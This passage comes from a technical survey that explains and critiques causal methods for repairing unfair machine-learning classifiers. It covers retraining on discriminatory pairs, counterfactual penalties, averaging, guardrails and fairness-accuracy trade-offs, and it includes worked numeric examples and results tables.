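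If one record in the pair describes a real person, the engineer can copy that person's recorded outcome to the altered record. This assumes that changing the protected attribute would not have changed the outcome. It also copies any bias in the records. Suppose the police re-arrested a Black defendant only because they patrol the defendant's neighbourhood heavily. Copying that outcome trains the network to rate an otherwise identical white defendant as high-risk too, and to keep its high-risk rating for the Black defendant.

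Du and Chen take each pair's label from the record that comes from the original test data. They do not make clear whether this label is the recorded outcome or the network's own prediction. Suppose the real record belongs to the woman and shows that she repaid. Using her recorded outcome would label both records "approve", whereas using the network's prediction would label both "refuse", and retraining would extend her unfair refusal to similar men.

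### CausalFT's retraining experiment

Du and Chen retrained models on pairs from CausalFT, which uses a causal graph to choose a second feature for special treatment during the search. They compared these models with others retrained on pairs from an unaided generator or from FairRF, the version that ranks features by correlation. Each approach used its best generator. They retrained each model five times and used CausalFT to test each retrained version ten times.

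The table shows how retraining with CausalFT changed the results for gender in Adult. All figures are in points of 0.01. *AUC* is the probability that a random person with a positive outcome scores higher than a random person with a negative one. F1 is explained below.

| Model | Share of discriminatory instances | Equal opportunity difference | Statistical parity difference | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
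|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | −21.9 | −8.6 | −4.3 | −5.0 | +3.2 | −2.7 |
| Six-layer network | −21.4 | −8.4 | −4.1 | −5.2 | +3.3 | −2.8 |
| Logistic regression | −8.1 | −2.8 | −1.9 | −1.3 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Random forest | −6.7 | −2.7 | −2.1 | −1.1 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

All three fairness measures improved for every type of model, especially the neural networks, which had discriminated the most before retraining. For the five-layer network, the share of inputs generated by CausalFT that were discriminatory instances fell from 36.1% to about 14%. The largest reduction was 29 percentage points, for race in COMPAS. The neural networks also lost the most accuracy, up to 5.8 percentage points for the six-layer network.

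Most of the improvement in the neural networks did not depend on CausalFT. These are the results for the five-layer network and gender in Adult, calculated from the differences that Du and Chen report:

| Source of the training pairs | Share of discriminatory instances | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalFT | −21.9 | −5.0 | +3.2 | −2.7 |
| Unaided generator | −18.4 | −2.3 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
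| FairRF's ranking | −17.5 | −2.0 | +1.7 | −1.6 |

Retraining on CausalFT's pairs reduced the share of discriminatory instances by 3.5 points more than retraining on the unaided generator's pairs, but it also lowered accuracy by 2.7 points more. Du and Chen describe the loss of quality as relatively small, which is true compared with the improvement over the original network but not compared with the improvement over ordinary retraining. For logistic regression, however, the unaided generator's pairs reduced the share of discriminatory instances by only 1.6 points, so most of the gain came from CausalFT.

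The final test also favours CausalFT, because only models retrained on its pairs were trained on the kind of input used in the test. It would be fairer to test every model on inputs from a generator that had not been used to retrain any of them.

Retraining on the final pairs would also expose the model to test data, because each pair contains a test record. Du and Chen say they prevented test data from leaking into retraining, but this is hard to reconcile with the procedure they describe. If the model did train on test records, its accuracy and fairness on new people could both be worse than reported.

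### Why did F1 rise?

It may seem odd that F1 improved while accuracy fell. F1 ignores the people whom the network correctly predicts to have a negative outcome:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct positive predictions, FP is the number of incorrect positive predictions, and FN is the number of incorrect negative predictions.

Du and Chen attribute the rise in F1 to extra positive examples, especially pairs whose "labels are corrected to maximize predicted positives". A made-up example shows that this could happen. Suppose 250 out of 1,000 people have high incomes. The original network correctly identifies 150 of them and wrongly includes 75 other people, so its accuracy is 82.5% and its F1 is 0.63. After retraining, it correctly identifies 220 but wrongly includes 195. Accuracy falls to 77.5%, and F1 rises to 0.66. These changes are close to those for the neural networks,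 but in this example they require positive predictions to rise from 225 to 415.

However, the explanation does not fit the labelling rule, which gives each pair the label of its original test record and does not deliberately favour positive labels. The rule could still produce many positive labels by accident. For example, most pairs will be positive if the label is the network's prediction and most of the real records belong to the group that the network favours. The numbers of positive and negative labels would show whether this happened, as would precision and recall, but the paper reports only F1.

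The fall in AUC suggests that a higher F1 does not mean a better network. AUC does not depend on the decision threshold, so a lower AUC means the network has become worse at ranking people. The higher F1 may simply come from giving more people a positive prediction, and lowering the original network's threshold might have done the same without retraining. This argument applies to the neural networks and the random forest but not to logistic regression, whose AUC rose.

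### What attribute-only pairs cannot teach

Retraining on attribute-only pairs has the same problems as weight repair. It cannot remove the indirect discrimination in Network 1, which requires everyone to have worked for eight years. It can also make Network 2 counterfactually unfair by removing the three-year correction for women.

A network can also replace the protected attribute with a mediator. In Adult, a network that has learned to ignore the gender column can recover much of the same information from the values "husband" and "wife" in the relationship column. Both records in an attribute-only pair have the same relationship value, so training on such pairs does not discourage this substitution.

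The obvious improvement is to pair each person with a counterfactual from a causal model. For Network 1, the woman who has worked for six years would share a label with a man who has worked for nine. Training on this pair would push the network to disregard the three-year difference between them.

### Choosing the inputs with a causal model

Engineers can also build the fairness requirement into training. The simplest way, as in Zuo and colleagues' Fair method, is to train only on features that do not descend from the protected attribute. In the worked example, this would prevent the lender from using years worked at all.

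Inferred background factors preserve more of that information. In the equation X = 10 − 3A + U, the woman with six years of work and her male counterfactual with nine both have U = −1. A network whose only input is U must give them the same output, but it can still give a different output for a woman who has worked longer.

Calculating U = X − 10 + 3A requires the right equation and each applicant's sex at the time of the decision. If being a woman actually reduces time worked by one year, not the three years the equation assumes, every woman's U will be two years too high. Where the law forbids using sex as an input, a lender may not be able to calculate U, even though the network would receive only the result.

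### Penalising counterfactual differences

A third option is to let the network use every feature, but add a penalty when its predictions for a person and their counterfactual differ. Russell and colleagues did this for several candidate causal models at once. Kher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, use a single causal graph and learn its equations with neural networks.

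In the causal graph, the protected attribute A and the background factors U both influence the features X. One network learns to generate X from A and random noise that stands for U. A second network learns to infer plausible values of U from a person's X and A. The method can then keep the inferred U, change A and generate new features, so it also updates the descendants of A.

Kher and colleagues add a consistency condition to keep errors in the inferred U from distorting the counterfactuals. When the networks set A to the same value for everyone, the features they generate should have the same distribution as the features of people who actually have that value. This condition is valid only if A and the features share no hidden common cause, an assumption built into the paper's causal graph.

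Even a consistent model may be one of many that fit the data, so Kher and colleagues offer an optional preference for counterfactuals close to the actual record. In the earlier example of permanent jobs, this would favour the model in which 20% of people would have a different job status as the other sex over the one in which 80% would. Under the favoured model, the network would have approved 40% of the women without permanent jobs if they had been men, compared with 100% under the other model. The preference therefore selects the smallest amount of discrimination compatible with the data, although the data do not support that model over the other.

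The final stage trains the predictor h to minimise

prediction error + λ · fairness penalty

where λ sets the importance of fairness. The penalty is

(1/nq) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖ averageₖ Φ(h(Xᵢⱼₖ, aⱼ)) − averageₖ Φ(h(X′ᵢⱼₖ, aᵢ)) ‖²

Here i indexes n people, and j indexes q randomly chosen values of the protected attribute. Xᵢⱼₖ is the k-th set of features generated for person i with the attribute aⱼ, and X′ᵢⱼₖ is the k-th set generated with the person's own attribute aᵢ. The function Φ maps each prediction to a vector so that two distributions have the same average vector only if they are identical.

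For each person, the squared distance equals the numerator of Fu and colleagues' measure, s_PP + s_QQ − 2·s_PQ. But they pooled everyone's outputs, so one person's advantage could offset another's disadvantage. This penalty prevents that by comparing the distributions for one person at a time.

Kher and colleagues criticise earlier methods for comparing only average predictions. Suppose a woman scores 0.5, and her two equally likely male counterfactuals score 0.3 and 0.7. The counterfactuals also average 0.5, but a bank with a threshold of 0.6 would refuse her and approve one of them. The new penalty would be nonzero in this case, unlike a penalty on the difference in averages.

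The experiments used 5,000 artificial insurance records and a real crime dataset with 1,794 training records and 121 features. Kher and colleagues plotted predictive performance against fairness for several values of λ and fitted a line for each penalty. They conclude from the areas under these lines that their penalty gives a better trade-off than an earlier one by Grari and colleagues. They give no table of results, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

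The comparison is also narrower than the paper's claims. Both lines use the new counterfactual generator, so they do not show whether it is better than earlier ones. The new penalty minimises the fairness score itself, which gives it an advantage. The insurance data could have provided an independent check, because their equations are known and so the exact counterfactuals can be calculated.

### Fairness as a logical statement

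Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, express the requirement in logic. They use *Logic Tensor Networks*, a framework that trains a neural network to make a list of statements as true as possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. If D(x) is the network's prediction for person x, the main statements are:

- For every person with a positive recorded outcome: D(x).
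- For every person with a negative recorded outcome: not D(x).
- For every person x and each counterfactual x′ of that person: D(x) ↔ D(x′).

The double arrow means that both predictions should be positive or both negative. To calculate how true this is, let u and v be the two predictions. The framework scores "u and v" as u·v, and "if u then v" as 1 − u + u·v. Requiring the implication in both directions gives

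truth of (u ↔ v) = (1 − u + u·v) · (1 − v + u·v)

This formula rewards confidence as well as equality. Two predictions of 0.9 have a truth value of 0.83, but predictions of 0.9 and 1 have a truth value of 0.90, even though they differ. The truth value is 1 only when both predictions are 0 or both are 1.

The counterfactuals come from a *causal normalizing flow*, a neural network that estimates the equations from data and a given causal graph. The flow updates the descendants of the protected attribute. Heilmann and colleagues' training method also accepts counterfactuals from any other generator, so an engineer with a better causal model could use that model instead.

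The table gives results for gender in Adult and race in COMPAS. Unfairness is the average squared difference between the predictions for a person and for their counterfactual.

| Training method | Adult accuracy | Adult unfairness | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy statements only | 78.2% | 0.160 | 67.1% | 0.156 |
| With the fairness statement | 75.8% | 0.065 | 67.5% | 0.047 |
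| With a fairness statement for each subgroup | 81.2% | 0.055 | 65.1% | 0.045 |
| Ordinary training on records and counterfactuals | 82.5% | 0.074 | 66.1% | 0.072 |
| Grari and colleagues' penalty | 77.7% | 0.216 | 68.5% | 0.107 |

Ordinary training on records and their counterfactuals is essentially the causal version of retraining on discriminatory pairs. It achieved about four-fifths of the best reduction in unfairness on Adult and three-quarters on COMPAS, and was more accurate than the fairest logical version on both. The counterfactual records therefore seem to account for most of the benefit, although the logical statements reduce unfairness further.

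The accuracy figures for Adult are low. About 76% of the people in the dataset have low incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about as accurate as the network trained with a single fairness statement. The comparison with Grari and colleagues is also uneven. Their method was trained on its own counterfactuals but tested on the flow's, which the logical versions had used in training. Heilmann and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

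Applying one fairness statement to everyone helped some groups more than others. On the Adult dataset, white men benefited most, and unfairness increased for women in the "other" ethnic group. Using a separate statement for each combination of gender and race mostly prevented this. The same problem could arise with a penalty that averages over people, because a small group has little influence on the total.

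Heilmann and colleagues also tried adding statements about other features that people cannot reasonably change. In COMPAS, changing age alone would have reversed unfavourable predictions more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Combined with the subgroup statements, a statement that age should not matter for Black defendants reduced unfairness from 0.045 to 0.025 and accuracy from 65.1% to 63.3%. On Adult, adding several such statements one after another worked less well. In one run, the first slightly reduced unfairness for the worst-off subgroup, but the next two raised it from 0.070 to 0.139.

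### Averaging over the protected attribute

Some repairs leave the trained model unchanged and alter what happens to its predictions. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run the model once with each value of the protected attribute and use the average:

f̂(x) = ½ · (f(x, 0) + f(x, 1))

Counterfactual Averaging for Fair Predictions changes the protected attribute in the input but does not update that attribute's descendants. Arévalo and Oliva explain that they use "counterfactual" only in this operational sense. The new prediction is the same for both values of the attribute, so it always passes the attribute-only test, and the lender does not need to know the applicant's sex.

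Averaging has no effect on Network 1, which does not use sex, but it changes Network 2's score from X + 3A to X + 1.5 for everyone. The woman with six years of work then scores 7.5, below the threshold of 8, while her male counterfactual with nine years scores 10.5. The repair halves the women's correction to 1.5, gives men the same 1.5, and makes a counterfactually fair network unfair.

Arévalo and Oliva prove that the average is statistically independent of the protected attribute if the other features are too. They accept that this condition fails in their datasets. They also claim that, after averaging, the gap in error rates between groups satisfies

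gap ≤ ½ · max over y of E[ |f(x, 0) − f(x, 1)| given Y = y ]

This bound is wrong when the groups have different features. For Network 1, the right-hand side is zero. But suppose that, among applicants who would repay, 70% of men and 50% of women have worked for at least eight years. Network 1 then has a 20-point gap in approval rates among applicants who would repay, and averaging doesn't change it. Arévalo and Oliva recommend the bound as a practical fairness certificate, so an auditor who followed their advice would certify that Network 1 has no gap.

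The experiments covered logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), but no neural networks. The table shows the percentage-point gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, before and after averaging. The protected attributes are sex in Adult, race in COMPAS and age in German Credit.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
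|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
| COMPAS | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German Credit | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

Accuracy changed little, ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.4. This is a good result for a repair that takes so little effort, but most of the gap remained in eight of the nine cases. The random forest on Adult kept 95% of its gap, presumably because it relied on other columns that are related to sex. The experiments do not include a model trained without the protected attribute, which would have been a useful comparison because it would also ignore that attribute when making predictions.

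### Guardrails from fairness invariants

*Fairness Invariants* describes a tool called Remi, which looks for the regions where a program discriminates and stops the program from making automatic decisions there. Remi labels each pair of inputs as fair if the decisions agree and unfair if they differ. It then trains a decision tree to predict these labels and turns the branches that lead to unfair pairs into rules.

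One example is a simple hiring program in which a lower college rank is better. The program hires anyone whose rank is 5 or below, or whose years of experience minus rank is more than −5. It never uses ethnicity, but in the artificial population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to a person's college rank. The program hires an applicant with 13 years of experience and a rank of 16 because 13 − 16 = −3. If the same applicant belonged to that ethnic group, their rank would be 21, and the program would reject them because 13 − 21 = −8.

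Because Remi updates the college rank along with ethnicity, it found 2,250 discriminatory instances among 30,000 applicants, and 97 rules covered 98% of them. One rule covered 301 instances, all applicants with college ranks between 14.6 and 17.25 and about 12 to 15 years of experience. AFT, an earlier tool that trains its tree on the program's decisions instead of on fair and unfair pairs, found none of the 2,250.

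When an applicant matches a rule, the program withholds its decision and refers the case to a person. This reduced the number of discriminatory instances from 2,250 to 2. But a withheld decision cannot count as a discriminatory instance, so the reduction shows only that the affected applicants match the rules. Whether they are treated fairly depends on the people who review the referred cases, about 7.5% of the total. Replacing the program with a decision tree trained on counterfactual labels did worse than leaving it unchanged, with 2,430 discriminatory instances among new applicants.

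Remi was also tested on 20 neural networks, 12 for Adult and eight for Bank Marketing. The guardrails reduced discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%, more than the retraining methods. The comparison gives the guardrails an advantage, because a retrained network has to decide every case, including the hard ones that Remi passes to a person.

For these networks, however, the pairs came from search tools such as Themis and ExpGA, which do not update descendants. If a neural network reproduced the hiring program exactly, those tools would find no discriminatory instances, and Remi would have nothing to learn a rule from.

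## Weighing fairness gains against accuracy

Most repairs that make a network fairer also make it less accurate. Retraining with CausalFT, for example, lowered accuracy by up to 5.8 percentage points. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how much fairness improves, how the engineer compares the gain with the loss, and whether the accuracy figure measures the right thing.

### Weights, limits and frontiers

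An engineer can minimize a weighted sum of unfairness and error, or limit how much accuracy the repair may lose. A third approach is to compare many networks and keep those on the *frontier*. A network is on the frontier if no other available network is at least as good on both fairness and accuracy and better on one of them.

In its search for a repair, CARE, the weight-repair tool, gives a weight of α to the error rate and 1 − α to the share of discriminatory instances under the attribute-only test. One point of accuracy therefore counts as much as α/(1 − α) points of discriminatory instances. At α = 0.8, the search gives up a point of accuracy only if this removes more than four points of discriminatory instances, while at α = 0.2 it only needs to remove more than a quarter of a point. CARE also rejects any repair that lowers accuracy by more than three points.

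Sun and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. On the Adult census data, α = 0.2 cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.83, a larger loss than CARE's own limit allows. On German Credit, accuracy barely depended on α. On Bank Marketing, the gap between age groups fell from 0.0544 to 0.001 with α = 0.1, but only to 0.0368 with α = 0.9.

With α above 0.7, the repaired Bank Marketing network was both fairer and more accurate than the original. The original was therefore not on the frontier between fairness and accuracy, and the first part of the fairness gain required no loss of accuracy. The two trade off only once a network reaches that frontier, so a repair that improves both may just mean that the original network was poorly trained.

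Sun and colleagues chose α separately for each network after looking at these results, and they leave automatic selection to future work. The choice is harder than it looks because α sets the balance between accuracy and discriminatory instances, while the reported results measure gaps between groups.

A weighted total can also miss a good compromise. Suppose three networks are available:

| Network | Accuracy | Discriminatory instances |
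|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% |
| Moderate repair | 87% | 6% |
| Strong repair | 85% | 1% |

The original network and both repairs are on the frontier. The moderate repair has a lower weighted total than the original only if α is below 0.57, and a lower total than the strong repair only if α is above 0.71, so no value of α selects it. Yet it is the only acceptable repair if the limit on accuracy loss is three points. A tool that searches with a weight and then applies a limit could reject the strong repair, raise α, and return to the original network.

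### A causal graph of repair methods

*Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal graph to compare many repair methods at once. The graph's variables are the settings and results of training runs, rather than the applicants or the network's neurons.

The researchers trained networks with five hidden layers on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with two protected attributes for each dataset. They applied 12 repair methods, six of which alter the training data, three the training process and three the finished predictions. They represented each method as a variable between 0 and 1. For a method with no adjustable setting, a value of 0.3 means that it was applied to 30% of the data. The outcomes were 12 measures of performance, group fairness, individual fairness and resistance to attack, many of them recorded on both the training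 and the test data. The researchers then used an algorithm called DiBS to learn a graph with 46 variables for each of the six combinations of dataset and attribute.

The effect of a repair method T on a measure Y is

E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

A method produces a trade-off if it improves one measure and worsens another. Ji and colleagues set T themselves, so they could detect a trade-off without a graph by comparing training runs, but they need the graph to explain it. Their algorithm considers every measure that influences both sides of the trade-off, and either side if it influences the other. It lists a measure as a cause if T changes it in a way that would improve one side and worsen the other.

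Trade-offs were common, but they depended on the fairness measure. When sex was the protected attribute in the Adult dataset, eight of the 12 methods showed a trade-off between accuracy and statistical parity difference. On COMPAS, most trade-offs involved the average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. Researchers who report only one fairness measure could therefore find a trade-off on one dataset and miss one on another.

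Measures on the training data appeared as causes 190 times, compared with 38 for measures on the test data and 29 for properties of the dataset. Among the fairness measures, the Theil index (a measure of inequality) appeared 42 times, the share of discriminatory instances 36 times and the average odds difference 30 times. Ji and colleagues advise developers to watch the Theil index and the average odds difference during training. However, training measures come before test measures in the process, so they have more chances to be a common cause.

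Repairing a network for one attribute can also affect fairness for another. On COMPAS, a fairness measure for sex conflicted with one for race under one method when the methods targeted sex, but under six when they targeted race. Fairness also conflicted with resistance to attack so often that Ji and colleagues call this trade-off inevitable.

The explanations are less certain than the trade-offs. An intervention on test accuracy is hard to define, because there are many ways to raise accuracy by a point and they may affect fairness differently. The six graphs had 138 arrows on average, but only 14 arrows appeared in all of them. Six PhD students reviewed parts of each graph and rejected between 1.8% and 10.2% of the arrows. These low rates may only mean that an arrow between two related measures usually looks plausible.

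### Choosing a repair from inside the network

An engineer who cannot try every method needs a way to choose one. Zhang and Sun (2022) showed in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* that a poor choice can reduce fairness or accuracy. They applied nine methods to ten combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and 18 of the 90 repairs widened the gap between groups. On COMPAS, a method that reverses uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group lowered accuracy by more than 30%.

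Measures of group and individual fairness often moved in opposite directions. *Reweighing*, which gives some training records more influence than others, narrowed the gap between groups in all ten cases but increased individual discrimination in eight. On German Credit, all four methods that alter the training process made the network more accurate. But that network started at 63.3% accuracy, compared with about 72% for the similar one in Ji and colleagues' study, so it had plenty of room to improve.

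Zhang and Sun choose a type of repair by looking for the source of the unfairness:

1. Hold one input feature or hidden neuron at a fixed value and measure the network's unfairness. Repeat this for other values and take the average.
2. Call the feature or neuron "responsible" if this average is higher than the network's original unfairness.
3. If no more than 10% of the features and no more than 10% of the neurons are responsible, alter the finished predictions.
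4. Otherwise, calculate how unevenly the effects are spread among the responsible features and among the responsible neurons, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the effects are more uneven among the features, alter the training data. If not, alter the training process.

For the sex attribute in the Adult dataset, the original gap was 0.249. Three of the 12 features (25%) and 33 of the 124 neurons (27%) were responsible for it. The spread was 0.041 for the features and 0.152 for the neurons, so Zhang and Sun altered the training process. The best method for doing this removed almost the entire gap. The causal analysis took less than ten minutes in every case.

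The chosen repair narrowed the group gap the most in seven of the ten cases. When Zhang and Sun subtracted the loss of accuracy from the gain in fairness, it came first in all ten. For individual discrimination, it came first in eight. Subtracting accuracy loss from fairness gain treats a point of accuracy as worth one point of fairness, as α = 0.5 does in CARE's formula. A different weighting could change which repair comes first.

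Zhang and Sun designed the rule after studying the same ten cases, so its perfect score is also not an independent test. They repeated the test with new random splits and altered records, but only for Adult. The rule selects only a type of repair. Within the types that alter training or predictions, they picked the method with the best results, which an engineer can identify only after trying the methods.

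Step 2 seems to have the same problem as CARE's ranking of neurons, and would overlook H₁ in the small lending network. If holding a neuron fixed makes the network less fair, that neuron was probably offsetting the unfairness.

Ji and colleagues also used their graphs to choose repairs, and compared the results with Zhang and Sun's method. The table gives the changes in percentage points. "Gap" is the size of the statistical parity difference.

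| Dataset and attribute | Original accuracy | Change, Zhang and Sun | Change, Ji and colleagues | Original gap | Change, Zhang and Sun | Change, Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.0% | −1.0 | −1.4 | 17.3 | −6.1 | −17.2 |
| Adult, race | 84.9% | −1.7 | −2.1 | 9.7 | −3.0 | −9.4 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67.3% | −0.3 | +1.0 | 15.8 | −11.6 | −14.9 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.4% | −0.5 | +0.7 | 16.1 | −9.3 | −14.0 |
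| German Credit, sex | 72.3% | −0.5 | +1.0 | 6.9 | −2.3 | −6.6 |
| German Credit, age | 72.0% | −0.5 | +3.1 | 9.2 | −3.2 | −5.5 |

Ji and colleagues' choices narrowed the gap more in every case and raised accuracy in four. But their approach can combine several methods and apply each at partial strength, whereas Zhang and Sun's selects a single method. An ordinary search over the same combinations, without a causal graph, might have done as well, but the study does not include such a search. The largest gain in accuracy, 3.1 points, means about nine more people classified correctly in a test set of 300.

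### The cost of removing each causal path

The experiments compare repair methods. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, instead ask which causal path is expensive to remove. Their *path-specific excess loss* is the increase in prediction error when the best predictor must have no effect along one more path:

excess loss = error after removing the path − error before removing it

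The protected attribute's effect along the permitted paths must be the same for the prediction as for the recorded outcome. This prevents the predictor from replacing the effect of a forbidden path with a larger effect along a permitted one.

The earlier equations for years worked (X = 10 − 3A + U) and savings (S = 3X − 5A + V) show how the loss of accuracy can differ. Suppose a lender wants to predict savings S (in thousands of dollars), half the applicants are women (A = 1), and U has a standard deviation of five years. If the lender considers only linear formulas and judges them by average squared error, the best predictors are as follows (each also includes a constant).

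| Paths removed | Predictor | Gap between the sexes | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3X − 5A | $14,000 | 0 |
| Direct | 3X | $9,000 | 6.25 |
| Direct and indirect | The same figure for everyone | 0 | 274 |

Removing the direct path closes $5,000 of the gap and adds 6.25 to the error. Removing the indirect path as well closes the other $9,000 and adds another 267.75. Plečko and Bareinboim divide the reduction in the gap by the extra error to get a *causal fairness/utility ratio*. Ignoring signs, the ratio here is 0.8 for the direct path and about 0.03 for the indirect path.

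Most of the added error, 225 of the 274, arises because the predictor no longer distinguishes between people of the same sex who have worked for different numbers of years. The formula 3X + 9A keeps those distinctions. It closes the whole gap, is counterfactually fair if the equations are right, and adds only 49 to the error. However, its direct effect of +9 cancels an indirect effect of −9, and Plečko and Bareinboim require each effect to be zero separately. The amount of error that causal fairness adds therefore depends heavily on whether effects along different paths may cancel.

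This could matter in court. The business necessity exception in US law applies only if no less discriminatory practice works as well. Plečko and Bareinboim note that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a loss of accuracy as a justification. In this example, a lender could claim that fairness requires a loss of 274 when a different fair formula would lose only 49. But a rule against using sex as an input would exclude the formula with the smaller loss.

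The accuracy lost by removing each path also depends on the order of removal. With direct, indirect and spurious paths there are six possible orders, and Plečko and Bareinboim average over all of them. They train the predictors as neural networks with a penalty for each unwanted effect, and look for the smallest penalty at which statistical tests on separate data detect no violation. With a small test set, the tests detect fewer violations, so the chosen penalty could be too weak.

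Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to 2018 US census data to predict government employees' salaries. Removing a path never reduced the error. Removing the indirect path increased the error most, while removing the direct path reduced the gap most per unit of extra error. From this and two other datasets, they conclude that causal fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Other researchers have found the trade-off negligible, but Plečko and Bareinboim point out that such studies often use criteria that a perfect predictor satisfies, such as equal error rates. Their own results assume no hidden confounders.

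### When a fairer policy is worse for everyone

Predictive accuracy is rarely the final goal. A college may want many of its students to graduate and also want a diverse student body. Nilforoshan and colleagues, in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, ask what causal fairness does to goals like these. In their example, a college can admit only a certain share of its applicants, and a decision-maker values an applicant with record x at

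u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · (1 if from the under-represented group, otherwise 0)

People may choose different values of λ, as long as it is not negative. The paper's theorem states that a policy satisfying counterfactual or path-specific fairness is almost always *strongly dominated*, meaning that there is another policy, with the same number of places, that all of these people would prefer. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the alternative produced more graduates and admitted more students from the under-represented group. The theorem also covers causal versions of equal error rates.

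The reasoning starts from the frontier. Any policy there admits the most promising applicants within each group, so it amounts to one threshold per group. Causal fairness adds further equations that the thresholds must satisfy, and they do so only by coincidence. The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They disagree only about how to weigh one group against another.
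- The values u(x) vary continuously, without large numbers of ties.
- "Almost always" leaves room for exceptions, but a slight change in the applicants would usually remove them.

In the simulation, where the college knows only race and test scores, counterfactual fairness leads to a lottery. A lender that knows only each applicant's sex and whether they have a permanent job could face the same problem. Suppose any applicant might or might not have had a permanent job as the other sex, and men with jobs have the highest chance of approval, say 90%. Counterfactual fairness requires this 90% to equal an average of the chances for women with and without jobs. Neither chance can exceed 90%, so both must be 90%. The chance for men without jobs is also an average of these two, so every applicant has a 90% chance, with or without a job.

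Nilforoshan and colleagues describe an exception. If changing race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, the college can use thresholds that differ by that amount. Network 2 works this way, but only if U would be the same for either sex, which can't be tested. Without that assumption, the lottery may be the only policy that satisfies exact counterfactual fairness. A definition that tolerated small differences would be less restrictive.

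Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to affect admission does not share the goals in the theorem's formula. For that person, the theorem shows what following the principle gives up, but it is no reason to abandon the principle. The theorem also proves that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is. That policy may use a separate threshold for each group, which the law may forbid.

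Another reply is that counterfactual fairness was originally defined for predictions, while the theorem concerns decisions. A college could make a counterfactually fair estimate of each applicant's preparation and then set its admission policy openly. The theorem also applies only partly to *counterfactual predictive parity*, a causal definition which requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted. A policy on the frontier can sometimes satisfy this requirement, although Nilforoshan and colleagues show that it cannot in some common cases where the under-represented group has a lower graduation rate.

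### When the labels record past discrimination

All these comparisons treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If those outcomes are biased, a fairer network can look less accurate because its predictions differ from them.

Artificial data make this easy to check, because whoever creates the data knows the true outcomes. Suppose a company employs 100 men and 100 women, with ten of each at every skill level from 1 to 10. Everyone at level 5 or above is qualified for promotion. Past managers recorded men correctly, but recorded women as qualified only at level 7 or above. The table compares four networks.

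| Minimum level for men | Minimum level for women | Gap in promotion rates | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 20 points | 100% | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 90% | 80% |

The network that copies the managers' bias has perfect accuracy on the records. The three fair networks each score ten points lower on them, even though one makes no mistakes and the last treats qualified men as unfairly as the managers treated women. An engineer who relied on the records would therefore have no reason to prefer the correct threshold.

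Equal opportunity does not solve the problem. The first network promotes everyone recorded as qualified, so its equal opportunity difference on the records is zero. But it promotes all 60 men who are actually qualified and only 40 of the 60 women who are.

Real data would include only the managers' records, so the last column of the table would be unknown. Plečko and Bareinboim's excess loss would count the ten points as a loss caused by fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem has a similar weakness in practice, since a college has to use past records to estimate each applicant's chance of graduating.

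A label can reflect discrimination and still be correct. If a borrower defaults on a loan after losing a job to a prejudiced employer, the default still happened, and ignoring that risk really does make predictions of default less accurate. A manager's rating or a re-arrest, by contrast, may not accurately reflect what the person did. Engineers therefore need to know whether a label is a mistake or a true record of an unfair outcome before they weigh fairness against accuracy, and they can't determine this from the dataset alone.

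### How a few labels change individual decisions

*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) examines how much one person's prediction depends on the training labels. The method searches for a *counterfactual dataset*, a copy of the training data in which changing a few labels leads to a different prediction for that person. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels out of 10,000, so the method cannot try every combination and instead ranks the labels in two ways.

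The first ranking replaces the network with linear regression, where the prediction for a person with features x is a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = Σ zᵢyᵢ, with z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here X contains the features of all training records, and yᵢ is the label of record i. A label with a large weight zᵢ, positive or negative, has a strong influence. The second ranking uses the network itself and gives higher scores to training records that activate the same hidden neurons as the person's record. The method averages the two scores, changes the highest-scoring labels, retrains the network and checks the prediction.

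Kim and colleagues tested over 1,100 people from seven datasets and allowed the search to change about 0.1% of the labels. The table gives the results for the four larger datasets, with 200 people tested in each.

| Dataset | Training records | Labels the search could change | Predictions reversed | Reversed by random choice of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 3,702 | 4 | 27 (13.5%) | 10 (5%) |
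| Credit default | 18,000 | 18 | 18 (9%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Bank Marketing | 18,292 | 19 | 24 (12%) | 9 (4.5%) |
| Adult | 27,132 | 28 | 44 (22%) | 15 (7.5%) |

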